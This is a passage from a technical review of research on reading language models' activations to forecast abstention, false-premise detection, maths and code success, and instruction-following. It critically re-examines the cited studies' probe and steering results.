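Lavi and colleagues also added their direction to the activations at different strengths. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. At the highest strength in the opposite direction, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones. Steering changes how readily a model abstains without making it much better at choosing when to. The effect is large partly because step 2 selects the direction that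 does most to make the model write "unanswerable".

A question can also be unanswerable because it is ambiguous. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" has more than one answer, but "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" does not. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed a direction from 64 such pairs and did the same with pairs of questions about real and invented entities and pairs of harmless and harmful requests. The two prompts in each pair share a template, so the directions reflect fewer irrelevant differences. In Qwen3-4B, these directions had larger effects than directions computed from unrelated sets of questions.

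Before steering, the model confidently gave a wrong date when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant. Adding a direction also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered. The ambiguity direction worked even though activations for ambiguous and clear questions hardly separated at any layer, so a direction can be useful for steering and still be a poor detector.

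The three directions had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 at the layers where they worked best, but steering with one often affected the others. The model initially responded that it did not recall a film character who does not exist. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request direction, it invented an actress for the role. Reducing unwanted refusals in this way could lead to more made-up answers.

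Detection may also transfer between models more easily than steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests both on trivia questions that models often can't answer. Probes moved from one model to another kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering with difference-of-means directions moved in the same way produced only 30 to 79% of the increase in abstention produced by the second model's own direction.

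### When there is no settled answer

"Are we alone in the universe?" is unanswerable whatever passage comes with it. It comes from SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They took questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27% asked for a personal preference, 25% had no scientific consensus, 23% were philosophical and 15% asked about the future. The remaining 10% were maths problems with an unspecified quantity, though some of these can still be given a useful answer. In one, John has earned 24 dollars and spends either 3 or 5 dollars a week, so a good reply could say that the money will last either 8 weeks or 4.8.

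The 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware come from other datasets, including TriviaQA. Yin and colleagues chose those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but people on Quora still word their questions differently from people who write trivia. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how much this difference helps a classifier tell the two groups apart. Probes on the activations at the last prompt token reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, but a classifier that uses only how often each word appears in a question reached 0.87.

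A fairer test is to apply the probe to questions written in a different style. Wagner applied the SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B to plain factual questions about real and invented countries, where its AUROC was 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions and tested on SelfAware reached 0.64. The directions that Lavi and colleagues derived from passages also partly worked on SelfAware, where F1 rose from 46–57% to 71–79% after they reset the threshold. Different kinds of unanswerable question therefore seem to share part of a signal, but a much weaker one than an AUROC of 0.97 suggests.

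### When the question rests on a false premise

CREPE, which includes the question about how power plants store current, avoids this difference in style because all its questions come from the same forum. Yu and colleagues also wrote out each false assumption and its correction. They found that question-answering systems in 2022 were moderately good at identifying what a question assumes but struggled to judge whether the assumption was true.

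Wagner tested the same five models on 500 CREPE questions with false premises and 500 without. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC for each method.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the model's own answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.69–0.73 |
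| Difference of means on activations | 0.74–0.78 |

The models were about as confident in their answers to questions with false premises as to sound ones, so their confidence barely helps detect false premises. A probe on the activations does better, but at an AUROC of 0.76 it still ranks about one in four pairs of sound and false-premise questions in the wrong order. The probes trained on SelfAware reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without retraining.

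The word counts are a weak baseline because they capture only part of the information in a question's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a text embedding model for their text-only predictor, and a similar predictor might recognise common misconceptions without access to the language model's activations. Wagner's results show that activations contain information about false premises, but they don't show that this information is specific to the model, and they won't until someone tests such a predictor.

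*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures on questions that annotators had edited. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise and is paired with the same question about OpenAI. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's last-token activations was about 89% accurate on English questions and 79% accurate on Khmer translations, so it does not depend only on English wording.

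However, it may detect that "Google" and "ChatGPT" are an unusual combination instead of checking who released ChatGPT. That would not help with the power-plant question, because power plants and current often appear together. Some older datasets are easier still. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) describes one that includes a question asking why drinking water causes cancer. According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models handle such obvious falsehoods easily. The best evidence on subtle, naturally occurring false premises is therefore Wagner's, which shows a moderate signal in fairly small models.

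### From detecting a premise to correcting it

Models often fail to correct a false premise even when a probe can detect it. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B handled 30.6% of the English false-premise questions correctly, and 41.5% when they hinted that the premise might be false. With the hint, the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 58.5% to 72.1%. They gave the hint only with false-premise questions, so these results don't show whether it would also make the models object to sound questions.

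Wagner tested this on 120 CREPE questions of each kind, none of which were used to train the probe. Wagner used one prompt that only asked for an answer and another that told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Wagner also used the probe to choose which 35% of questions would get the second prompt, and compared this with choosing at random.

| Who gets the "check the premise" prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 3.1 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
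|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Telling the models to check every premise made them object to most questions, including most of the sound ones. Llama even denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The probe raised the precision of Llama's objections, meaning the share that concern a false premise, from 56% to 75%. Wagner says the probe roughly triples precision, but that figure is the ratio of justified to unjustified objections with the probe (42% to 14%), and this ratio was already 1.3 without it.

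The test also had as many false premises as sound questions. On the forum, only about a quarter of questions have a false premise. At the same rates of objection, half of the probe-selected objections would concern sound questions:

*0.25 × 0.42 / (0.25 × 0.42 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.5*

An objection can also contain a wrong correction. Wagner used an automatic measure to compare Llama's explicit objections to false premises with the corrections that Yu and colleagues had collected, and 53% matched. If the same share held for the questions the probe selects, only about 22% of false premises would get a correct objection. The measure misses some valid paraphrases, so the true figure could be higher.

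Bad premise checks can also worsen answers to ordinary questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examines this problem in systems that list a question's assumptions and look for false ones.

Models may leave false premises uncorrected partly because the question asks about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a test of Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each contradicted in five ways. The model tended to accept a falsehood when it was presupposed in a question about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It did not tend to do so when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. The test covered only one small model, but the contrast suggests that the model can have the relevant fact and not use it.

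Reasoning before answering does not reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning models failed to challenge 37 to 70% of false claims when the questions presupposed them most strongly. In a manual check of 240 answers that supported false claims, 57% had reasoning that showed uncertainty. In most of these cases, the models then made small errors while gathering evidence for the claim and gave a confident wrong answer.

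### Why a detector and an error forecaster can disagree

The question about A. A. Milne's birth year has a definite answer, so an unanswerability detector should classify it as answerable, but an error forecaster should give it a low score for Mistral 7B, which gets the year wrong. Conversely, a forecaster trained only on answerable trivia might give the unanswerable power-plant question a high score because the topic is familiar.

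Wagner shows the difference by dividing the SelfAware questions into three groups. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units. The answerability probe reads the last prompt token, while answer confidence comes from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer.

| Questions | Answerability probe | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.90 | 0.77 |
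| Answerable, model wrong | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| Unanswerable | −0.90 | −0.05 |

The answerability probe barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Confidence distinguishes them better, but it is similar for unanswerable questions and answerable ones that the model gets wrong. Correctness can also be predicted before the model answers. Wagner trained probes to do this from the activation at the last prompt token, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.64 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the other three. The same activation can therefore be used to predict both answerability and correctness, along different directions.

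This pattern could come from the labels, because the answerability probe was trained with correctly and incorrectly answered questions in the same class. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without the questions that the models got wrong. The retrained probe still grouped those questions with the answerable ones, separating them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Wagner concludes that the model's own representation groups them this way. But the answerable questions all come from the same few datasets, whether the model gets them right or not, so similar wording could also explain the grouping. CREPE can't be used to test this because its long answers have no simple right-or-wrong label.

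Unanswerability detectors and error forecasters sometimes disagree because of what counts as a correct answer. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks which style of architecture came after Early Gothic, but the passage doesn't contain the answer. An unanswerability detector should flag the question even if the model knows the answer from its training data. An error forecaster should then rate that model likely to be correct if the grader accepts any true answer, and unlikely if the grader accepts only "unanswerable".

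## Forecasting success on mathematics and code

Solving a competition problem, unlike recalling a birth year, may take hundreds of tokens of working, and a question-only probe makes its forecast before the model has written any of them. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) built three sets of maths problems so that Llama 3.1 8B solved half of each set when it wrote out its steps. Without written steps, it solved only 9% to 26%. The last prompt token's activation therefore probably doesn't contain a finished answer for most of these problems.

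A model's activations can still help to forecast its success. Afzal and colleagues trained a small neural network on the activations at the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It forecast success with 60% to 76% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A similar network that used only the text, as embedded by the older language model BERT, was 54% to 69% accurate. Forecasts from the activations were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Each test had about 1,000 problems, so the standard error is about 1.4 points at 70% accuracy, and the smallest differences could be due to chance.

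Whether a model solves a problem also depends on how much it may write. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran a small reasoning model on GSM8K word problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable conclusion were correct. Many failures at the lower limit therefore came from running out of tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the amount of reasoning affects accuracy mainly on problems that a model solves some of the time, and hardly at all on the easiest and hardest ones.

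### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues varied both the decoding method and the reasoning budget. They trained linear probes on several small Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The table shows their datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training and validation | Test |
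|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 5,979 | 1,319 |
| AMC | US school competitions | 800 | 2,975 |
| AIME | Harder US competition | 747 (1983–2024) | 30 (2025) |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming tasks | 572 | 341 |

They compared the probes with two text-only predictors. One uses only the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, counts each word and gives less weight to words that appear in many questions.

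The AMC problems come with a measure of how hard students found them, so Lugoloobi and colleagues could compare human difficulty with the model's success rate on the same questions. The difficulty scores come from *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which estimates them from human results using item response theory. In its simplest form, this theory gives each student an ability *θ* and each problem a difficulty *b*:

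*probability that the student solves the problem = σ(θ − b)*

A student whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has an even chance. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between each forecast and its target.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B low | GPT-OSS-20B medium | GPT-OSS-20B high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
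| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success rate: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predict how hard a problem is for students (0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model itself will solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Part of this gap comes from the labels. The human scores are continuous and based on many students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rates are based on only five answers per question, so they can take only six values and many questions have the same rate.

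Ties limit how high the correlation can go. Suppose the model always solves a share *f* of the questions and never solves the rest. If the forecasts themselves have no ties, the rank correlation is:

*ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3f(1 − f))*

If every success rate were 0 or 1, ties would keep the correlation below 1 even for a perfect forecast, with an AUROC of 1. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AMC problems is 60.3% at the low setting and 83.7% at the high one, so the maximum correlation would be 0.85 at the low setting and 0.64 at the high one. The probe's correlations of 0.58 and 0.40 are 68% and 63% of those maximums. Real success rates include values between 0 and 1, so the true maximums are higher, but ties could still account for much of the fall in the probe's correlation. Ties are less of a problem for the Qwen models, which have fifty answers per question, and those models also show a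 wide gap between human difficulty and success rate.

Human difficulty and the model's success rate seem to be separate signals. At every reasoning setting, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. As the model reasoned longer, the correlation between the probe's forecasts and those scores fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probe must therefore use something besides human difficulty, though the same problems might also be hard for other models.

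### Directions for difficulty

In an earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes to predict problem difficulty from the activations of 60 models, with 500 questions per dataset. The best correlations with human difficulty were 0.88 for AMC problems and 0.81 for programming tasks from the contest site Codeforces. On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores come from how other language models performed, the best correlation was 0.58.

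Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. But the labels for human and model difficulty came from different questions, and GSM8K's school problems probably cover a narrower range of difficulty. The later comparison on AMC problems doesn't have this weakness.

Model size made little difference on the AMC problems. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a curve in which the gap to a perfect correlation shrinks in proportion to *N*^−0.045, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would close only about 10% of the gap. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, one of the smallest models, reached a correlation of 0.84, although it presumably can't solve many competition problems. Recognising a problem that students find hard seems much easier than solving it.

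Topic may explain much of this ability. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the difficulty labels of DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. In three models, the probes' scores correlated with the labels at 0.82 to 0.87. Controlling for prompt length, topic and entropy (the model's uncertainty about its first token) reduced the correlation to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.43 for a DeepSeek model. In Llama, neither entropy (0.18) nor length (0.10) correlated strongly with difficulty by itself, so topic probably accounts for most of the drop. The probes also did worse on problems from MATH, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.47.

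Evidence is mixed on whether models use these directions when they solve problems. Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", which raised its accuracy on MATH problems and shortened its answers. In their example, however, the unsteered model repeats one word until it reaches the length limit, so steering may have helped mainly by breaking such loops.

Lee and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that respond to difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the selected heads to make hard problems look easier lowered a separately trained probe's score by 0.135, while changing randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The selected heads did better than random ones in the other two models, but the Qwen results don't support a special role for them.

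Researchers can also train a difficulty probe on how long a model reasons, without graded answers. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, measured how many tokens one reasoning model wrote on 497 olympiad problems. They then trained probes on four models' prompt activations to predict that number, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. The four probes ranked problems almost identically, and surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in their scores. Steering one model along the probe's direction changed the probe's later readings but not the length of the model's reasoning, so a direction can predict reasoning length while having little influence on it. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other directions that do affect reasoning length.

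### One answer or a majority vote

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct under greedy decoding and under majority vote, which takes the most common of five sampled answers. They report that these outcomes are more predictable than success rates, citing AUROCs mostly above 0.7 for the outcomes and moderate rank correlations for success rates, but the two measures have different scales. On the AMC problems, GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC for majority votes was 0.793 at the low setting and 0.691 at the high one. The formula above converts these to rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.24, lower than the 0.58 and 0.40 for success rates.

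They also suggest that greedy outcomes are generally easier to predict than majority votes, since greedy decoding has no sampling noise. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for votes. But this average weights MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 equally, and the model solved only two of the 30 AIME problems under greedy decoding. On the 5,000 MATH problems, the AUROC was 0.837 for greedy answers and 0.838 for votes. For the 7-billion-parameter version, votes were slightly easier to predict (0.845 against 0.827).

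The small AIME test also affects the opposite result, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the probe's average AUROC was 0.68 for greedy decoding and 0.85 for majority vote. Under majority vote, the model solved one AIME problem, and the probe's AUROC of 0.931 means it ranked that problem above 27 of the other 29. Under greedy decoding, the model solved none, so AUROC is undefined. These results don't establish that either decoding method makes outcomes easier to forecast.

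### Longer reasoning and weaker forecasts

The average AUROC of probes predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote would be correct fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at low to 92.0% at high. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that probes become less reliable as a model reasons longer. However, the accuracies are for MATH alone, and the AUROCs are averages over three datasets. The table lists each dataset separately and includes AMC, which is not in the averages.

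| Test set | Accuracy, low to high | Probe, low | Probe, medium | Probe, high | Word counts, low | Word counts, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.602 | 0.339 |
| AMC | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.625 |

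The probe did not get worse on MATH, where accuracy rose to 92.0%. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model got only two problems wrong at the high setting. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

The AMC results are better evidence of a real decline. AUROC falls by 0.10, and the standard error of each AUROC is only about 0.01 with 2,975 test questions.

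Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the signal is still there but in a nonlinear form. At the high setting, a small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This gap again comes from AIME, where the network scored 0.858 and the linear probe 0.375. The network scored 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K, both lower than the linear probe. It was also much worse at predicting success rates on the AMC problems, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40. The larger test sets therefore don't support this explanation.

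The word-count results are also evidence against attributing the whole decline to a change in how the model encodes the questions. Word counts are the same at every reasoning setting, yet the AUROC of predictions based on them fell from 0.692 to 0.625 on the AMC problems. At least part of the decline must therefore come from a change in which problems the model gets wrong, or in how many failures the predictor has to learn from.

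A stronger model leaves fewer failures in the training data. If the model's accuracy on the 640 AMC training questions matches its accuracy on the test, the probe has about 250 failures to learn from at the low setting and 100 at the high one. On MATH, the 6,000 training questions still provide about 480 failures at the high setting, which could explain why the probe still predicted well there. To test this, researchers could train the low-setting probe on only 100 failures and see whether it does as badly as the high-setting one.

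The number of failures can't fully explain why the probe's AUROC differs between models. GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting and the DeepSeek reasoning model both answered 91.4% of the MATH problems correctly, but the probe's AUROC was 0.842 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.739 for the DeepSeek model.

Longer reasoning does not by itself make correctness harder to predict. GPT-OSS-20B wrote about ten times as much on MATH at the high reasoning setting as at the low one, judging by the cost of its output at the same price per token, and the probe did just as well. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) also finds that correctness is highly predictable after only a few reasoning tokens. Longer reasoning may still make some outcomes less predictable, because the model may recover from a bad start or make a calculation error that the question gave no reason to expect.

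Lugoloobi and colleagues propose that as the reasoning setting rises, the length of a model's reasoning increasingly follows how hard humans find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. In their data, GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, and this pattern strengthens at higher settings. However, longer answers are also less likely to be correct at every setting, so length still helps predict failure.

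In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report far better forecasts for reasoning models. They combined problems from four competitions and balanced the solved and unsolved ones. Linear classifiers trained on activations at the last prompt token separated the two groups with 97% to 99% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and three other models. Among solved problems, those near the classifier's boundary took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those far from it.

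This doesn't show that reasoning models are easy to forecast in general. The competitions differ in difficulty, so a classifier could do well by recognising which competition a problem came from. Zhang and colleagues warn that their signal may partly reflect difficulty. AIME also has only 30 problems a year. If the data included several answers to the same problem, a random split could put that problem in both the training and test sets and inflate the accuracy.

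### Forecasting whether code will pass its tests

Di Cicco's probe for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.881 on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model passed 40.1% of the 444 tasks on its first attempt. Prompt length in tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting long task descriptions.

To control for this, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. For each of the 2,560 entries *hₖ*, a straight line fitted on the training tasks predicts the entry from the prompt's length, and the probe receives only what is left:

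*h′ₖ = hₖ − (aₖ + bₖ × prompt length)*

The AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. A straight line could miss a curved relationship, so Di Cicco also trained three nonlinear classifiers on length alone. None scored above 0.657, so length probably doesn't explain the remaining signal.

Length is a weak control, however, because the words in a task predict success much better than its length does. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, counts of each word had 0.86 and 0.84, and length had 0.64 and 0.61. For the DeepSeek model, word counts (0.83) beat the probe (0.81). Di Cicco's tasks come from the same collection and range from easy to hard, so word counts might come close to 0.881 there too. Testing the probe separately on easy, medium and hard tasks would help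 show whether it detects more than difficulty.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each task type, programming language and model. They changed one character, three characters or a whole token of the prompt, and checked whether the resulting program was both correct and secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder-33B to omit a check that stops an archive from writing files outside the chosen folder.

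The probes used the last prompt token's activation and had an average AUROC of about 0.70 for each of the three models. Differences in task difficulty can't explain much of this result, since every version of a prompt describes nearly the same task. But each token had 18 altered versions, which a random split would divide between the training and test sets. The probe could therefore learn which altered words tend to cause failures without detecting anything more general about the program the model will write.

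The probes predicted security flaws in handling outside input (average AUROC 0.753) better than unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption algorithm (0.674). Avoiding the first kind of flaw usually takes an extra check or transformation, while fixing the second often takes changing a single word. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model settles the structure of a program before it starts writing but chooses individual settings as it reaches them, which would explain why the prompt's activations predict the first kind better. They sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, though, and the pattern needs testing on new flaws.

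### Training on trivia or on the task itself

The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia predicted correctness on GSM8K at close to chance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on GSM8K itself, the AUROC for majority votes was 0.717 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.784 for the 7B version. Their study also differed in that the models could write out their working and the probes used logistic regression instead of a difference of means.

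The P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, since the base model and test questions stayed the same. Adding Python function problems and two other tasks to the predictor's trivia training made it much better at ranking the Python problems by how likely the model was to solve them.

A probe trained on trivia questions can do well by detecting how familiar a name or topic is. Familiarity is less useful for school word problems, which are nearly all about familiar things and differ more in the calculations they require. Training a probe on math problems lets it learn which features go with failure, though these features may be specific to one kind of mathematics. The table shows Lugoloobi and colleagues' results from moving probes between MATH and GSM8K.

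| Model | GSM8K test: trained on GSM8K | GSM8K test: trained on MATH | MATH test: trained on MATH | MATH test: trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 7B | 0.640 | 0.515 | 0.739 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-20B low | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.845 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS-20B medium | 0.629 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.540 |
| GPT-OSS-20B high | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.860 | 0.656 |

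Probes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B transferred well between MATH and GSM8K in both directions, while those for the DeepSeek model did not. For GPT-OSS-20B at the medium setting, training on MATH gave better forecasts on GSM8K than training on GSM8K did. MATH has more failures to learn from and probably a wider range of difficulty, which may matter more than an exact match with the test questions. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, GPT-OSS-20B's probes lost about 0.2 or more at every setting, so a probe that forecasts well on school problems may not forecast well on competition problems.

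## Forecasting whether an instruction will be followed

Many instructions can be checked automatically, much as tests check whether code works. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a collection of prompts whose instructions a simple program can verify. For example, the program can search a response for a banned word or measure its length. These checks need no reference answer and always give the same result for the same response. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls such instructions hard constraints. Soft constraints, such as those on style or coherence, need a second language model as judge.

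The checking program's rules still affect the label. A model told to end an email with a certain sentence could fail an exact match because it put one word in bold. For this reason, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) strips bold and italics before checking. One of its prompts asks for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The response passes only if it meets all four constraints. If a model met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

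A response can also follow an instruction and still be bad. A nonsensical essay without the letter "e" passes a check for that letter, and a refusal to write anything might pass if the only instruction is to avoid a certain word.

### Five instructions and a hundred tasks

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, tested whether a model's activations before it responds can predict whether it will follow an instruction. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, each with its own set of about 20 tasks, so a probe trained on it might learn to recognise the tasks rather than predict compliance. Heo and colleagues therefore made a simpler version, IFEval-simple, which combines five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about a programmer. The instructions are to include certain keywords, avoid certain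 keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, include placeholders, or end with a given sentence. The details, such as which keywords to include, vary with the task.

Heo and colleagues had four open chat models respond to the prompts under greedy decoding, then trained a linear probe to predict compliance from the last prompt token's activation. To see how the probe did on new tasks, they trained it on 70 tasks and tested it on the other 30, with all five types of instruction in both sets. For new instructions, they trained it on four types and tested it on the fifth. The first two columns of the table show the AUROCs at the layer that did best on new tasks.

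| Model | Probe, new tasks | Probe, new type of instruction | Type of instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the probe generalises to new tasks but not to new types of instruction. When they repeated the second test with all 25 types from IFEval, the probe still did badly. They infer that the models have no single direction for following instructions in general.

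The last column is a baseline that they do not report, estimated from the success rates they list for each type of instruction. It shows how well a forecast would do if it used only the type. Suppose a model follows 9 of 10 instructions of one type and 1 of 10 of another, and the forecast is 0.9 for the first type and 0.1 for the second. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The forecast puts 81 pairs in the right order, ties 18 and gets one wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90, although it cannot distinguish between prompts of the same type.

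This baseline is slightly higher than the probe's result on new tasks for all four models. The probe may therefore have learned only which types of instruction the model tends to follow. For example, Phi-3-mini followed every instruction about keyword frequency, so a probe that recognises this type will rank those prompts well.

Neither test shows whether the probe can predict which tasks will make a model break a particular instruction. The test on new tasks combines all five instruction types. The other test evaluates each type separately, but uses a probe that was not trained on that type. Computing the AUROC on new tasks separately for each type would show this and require no new data.

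The results at other tokens also fit this explanation. AUROCs at the end of the response were 0.72 to 0.86, about the same as before it began. Heo and colleagues take this as a sign that models may already "know" whether they will comply. But at the end, the response either contains the banned word or doesn't, so a probe that detects compliance should do much better there than at the start.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes, and used probes on the last prompt token's activation to predict which of the five would be missing from each recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time on 100 new dishes, compared with 65.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the ingredients differed widely in how often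 they were missing, from 19% of recipes for garlic to 94% for heavy cream. A forecast that uses only each ingredient's rate is right 77.4% of the time, which reduces the probe's advantage from 18.8 points to 6.4.

Even the 6.4 points may have little to do with the constraint. They come almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar, which many dishes never contain. As Agarwal points out, a Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce however the model was trained, so the probe may be detecting the cuisine. The garlic figure is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the fine-tuned models left out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any of the probes.

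### Steering and rewording

Heo and colleagues also tested whether shifting the models' activations along the probe's direction would improve compliance. For Llama 2 7B, the share of instructions followed rose from 57% to 59%, while a random direction lowered it to 55%. For the 13B model, it rose from 61% to 65%, while random directions gave an average of 54%. The results for those random directions had a standard deviation of 12 points, so some may have worked as well as the probe's direction. The quality of the 7B model's responses did not change.

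*Who is In Charge?* examines prompts in which the developer's instructions conflict with the user's. Steering made models comply more with whichever instruction they already seemed more likely to follow, but steering in random directions also increased compliance. A rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents compliance, unless random directions produce a clearly smaller rise.

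Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compute a separate vector for each instruction as the difference between the activations with and without that instruction in the prompt. Adding the vector improves compliance with constraints such as output format. The method doesn't need a general direction for following instructions. It also doesn't forecast compliance, because the vector reflects whether the prompt contains the instruction, not whether the model will follow it.

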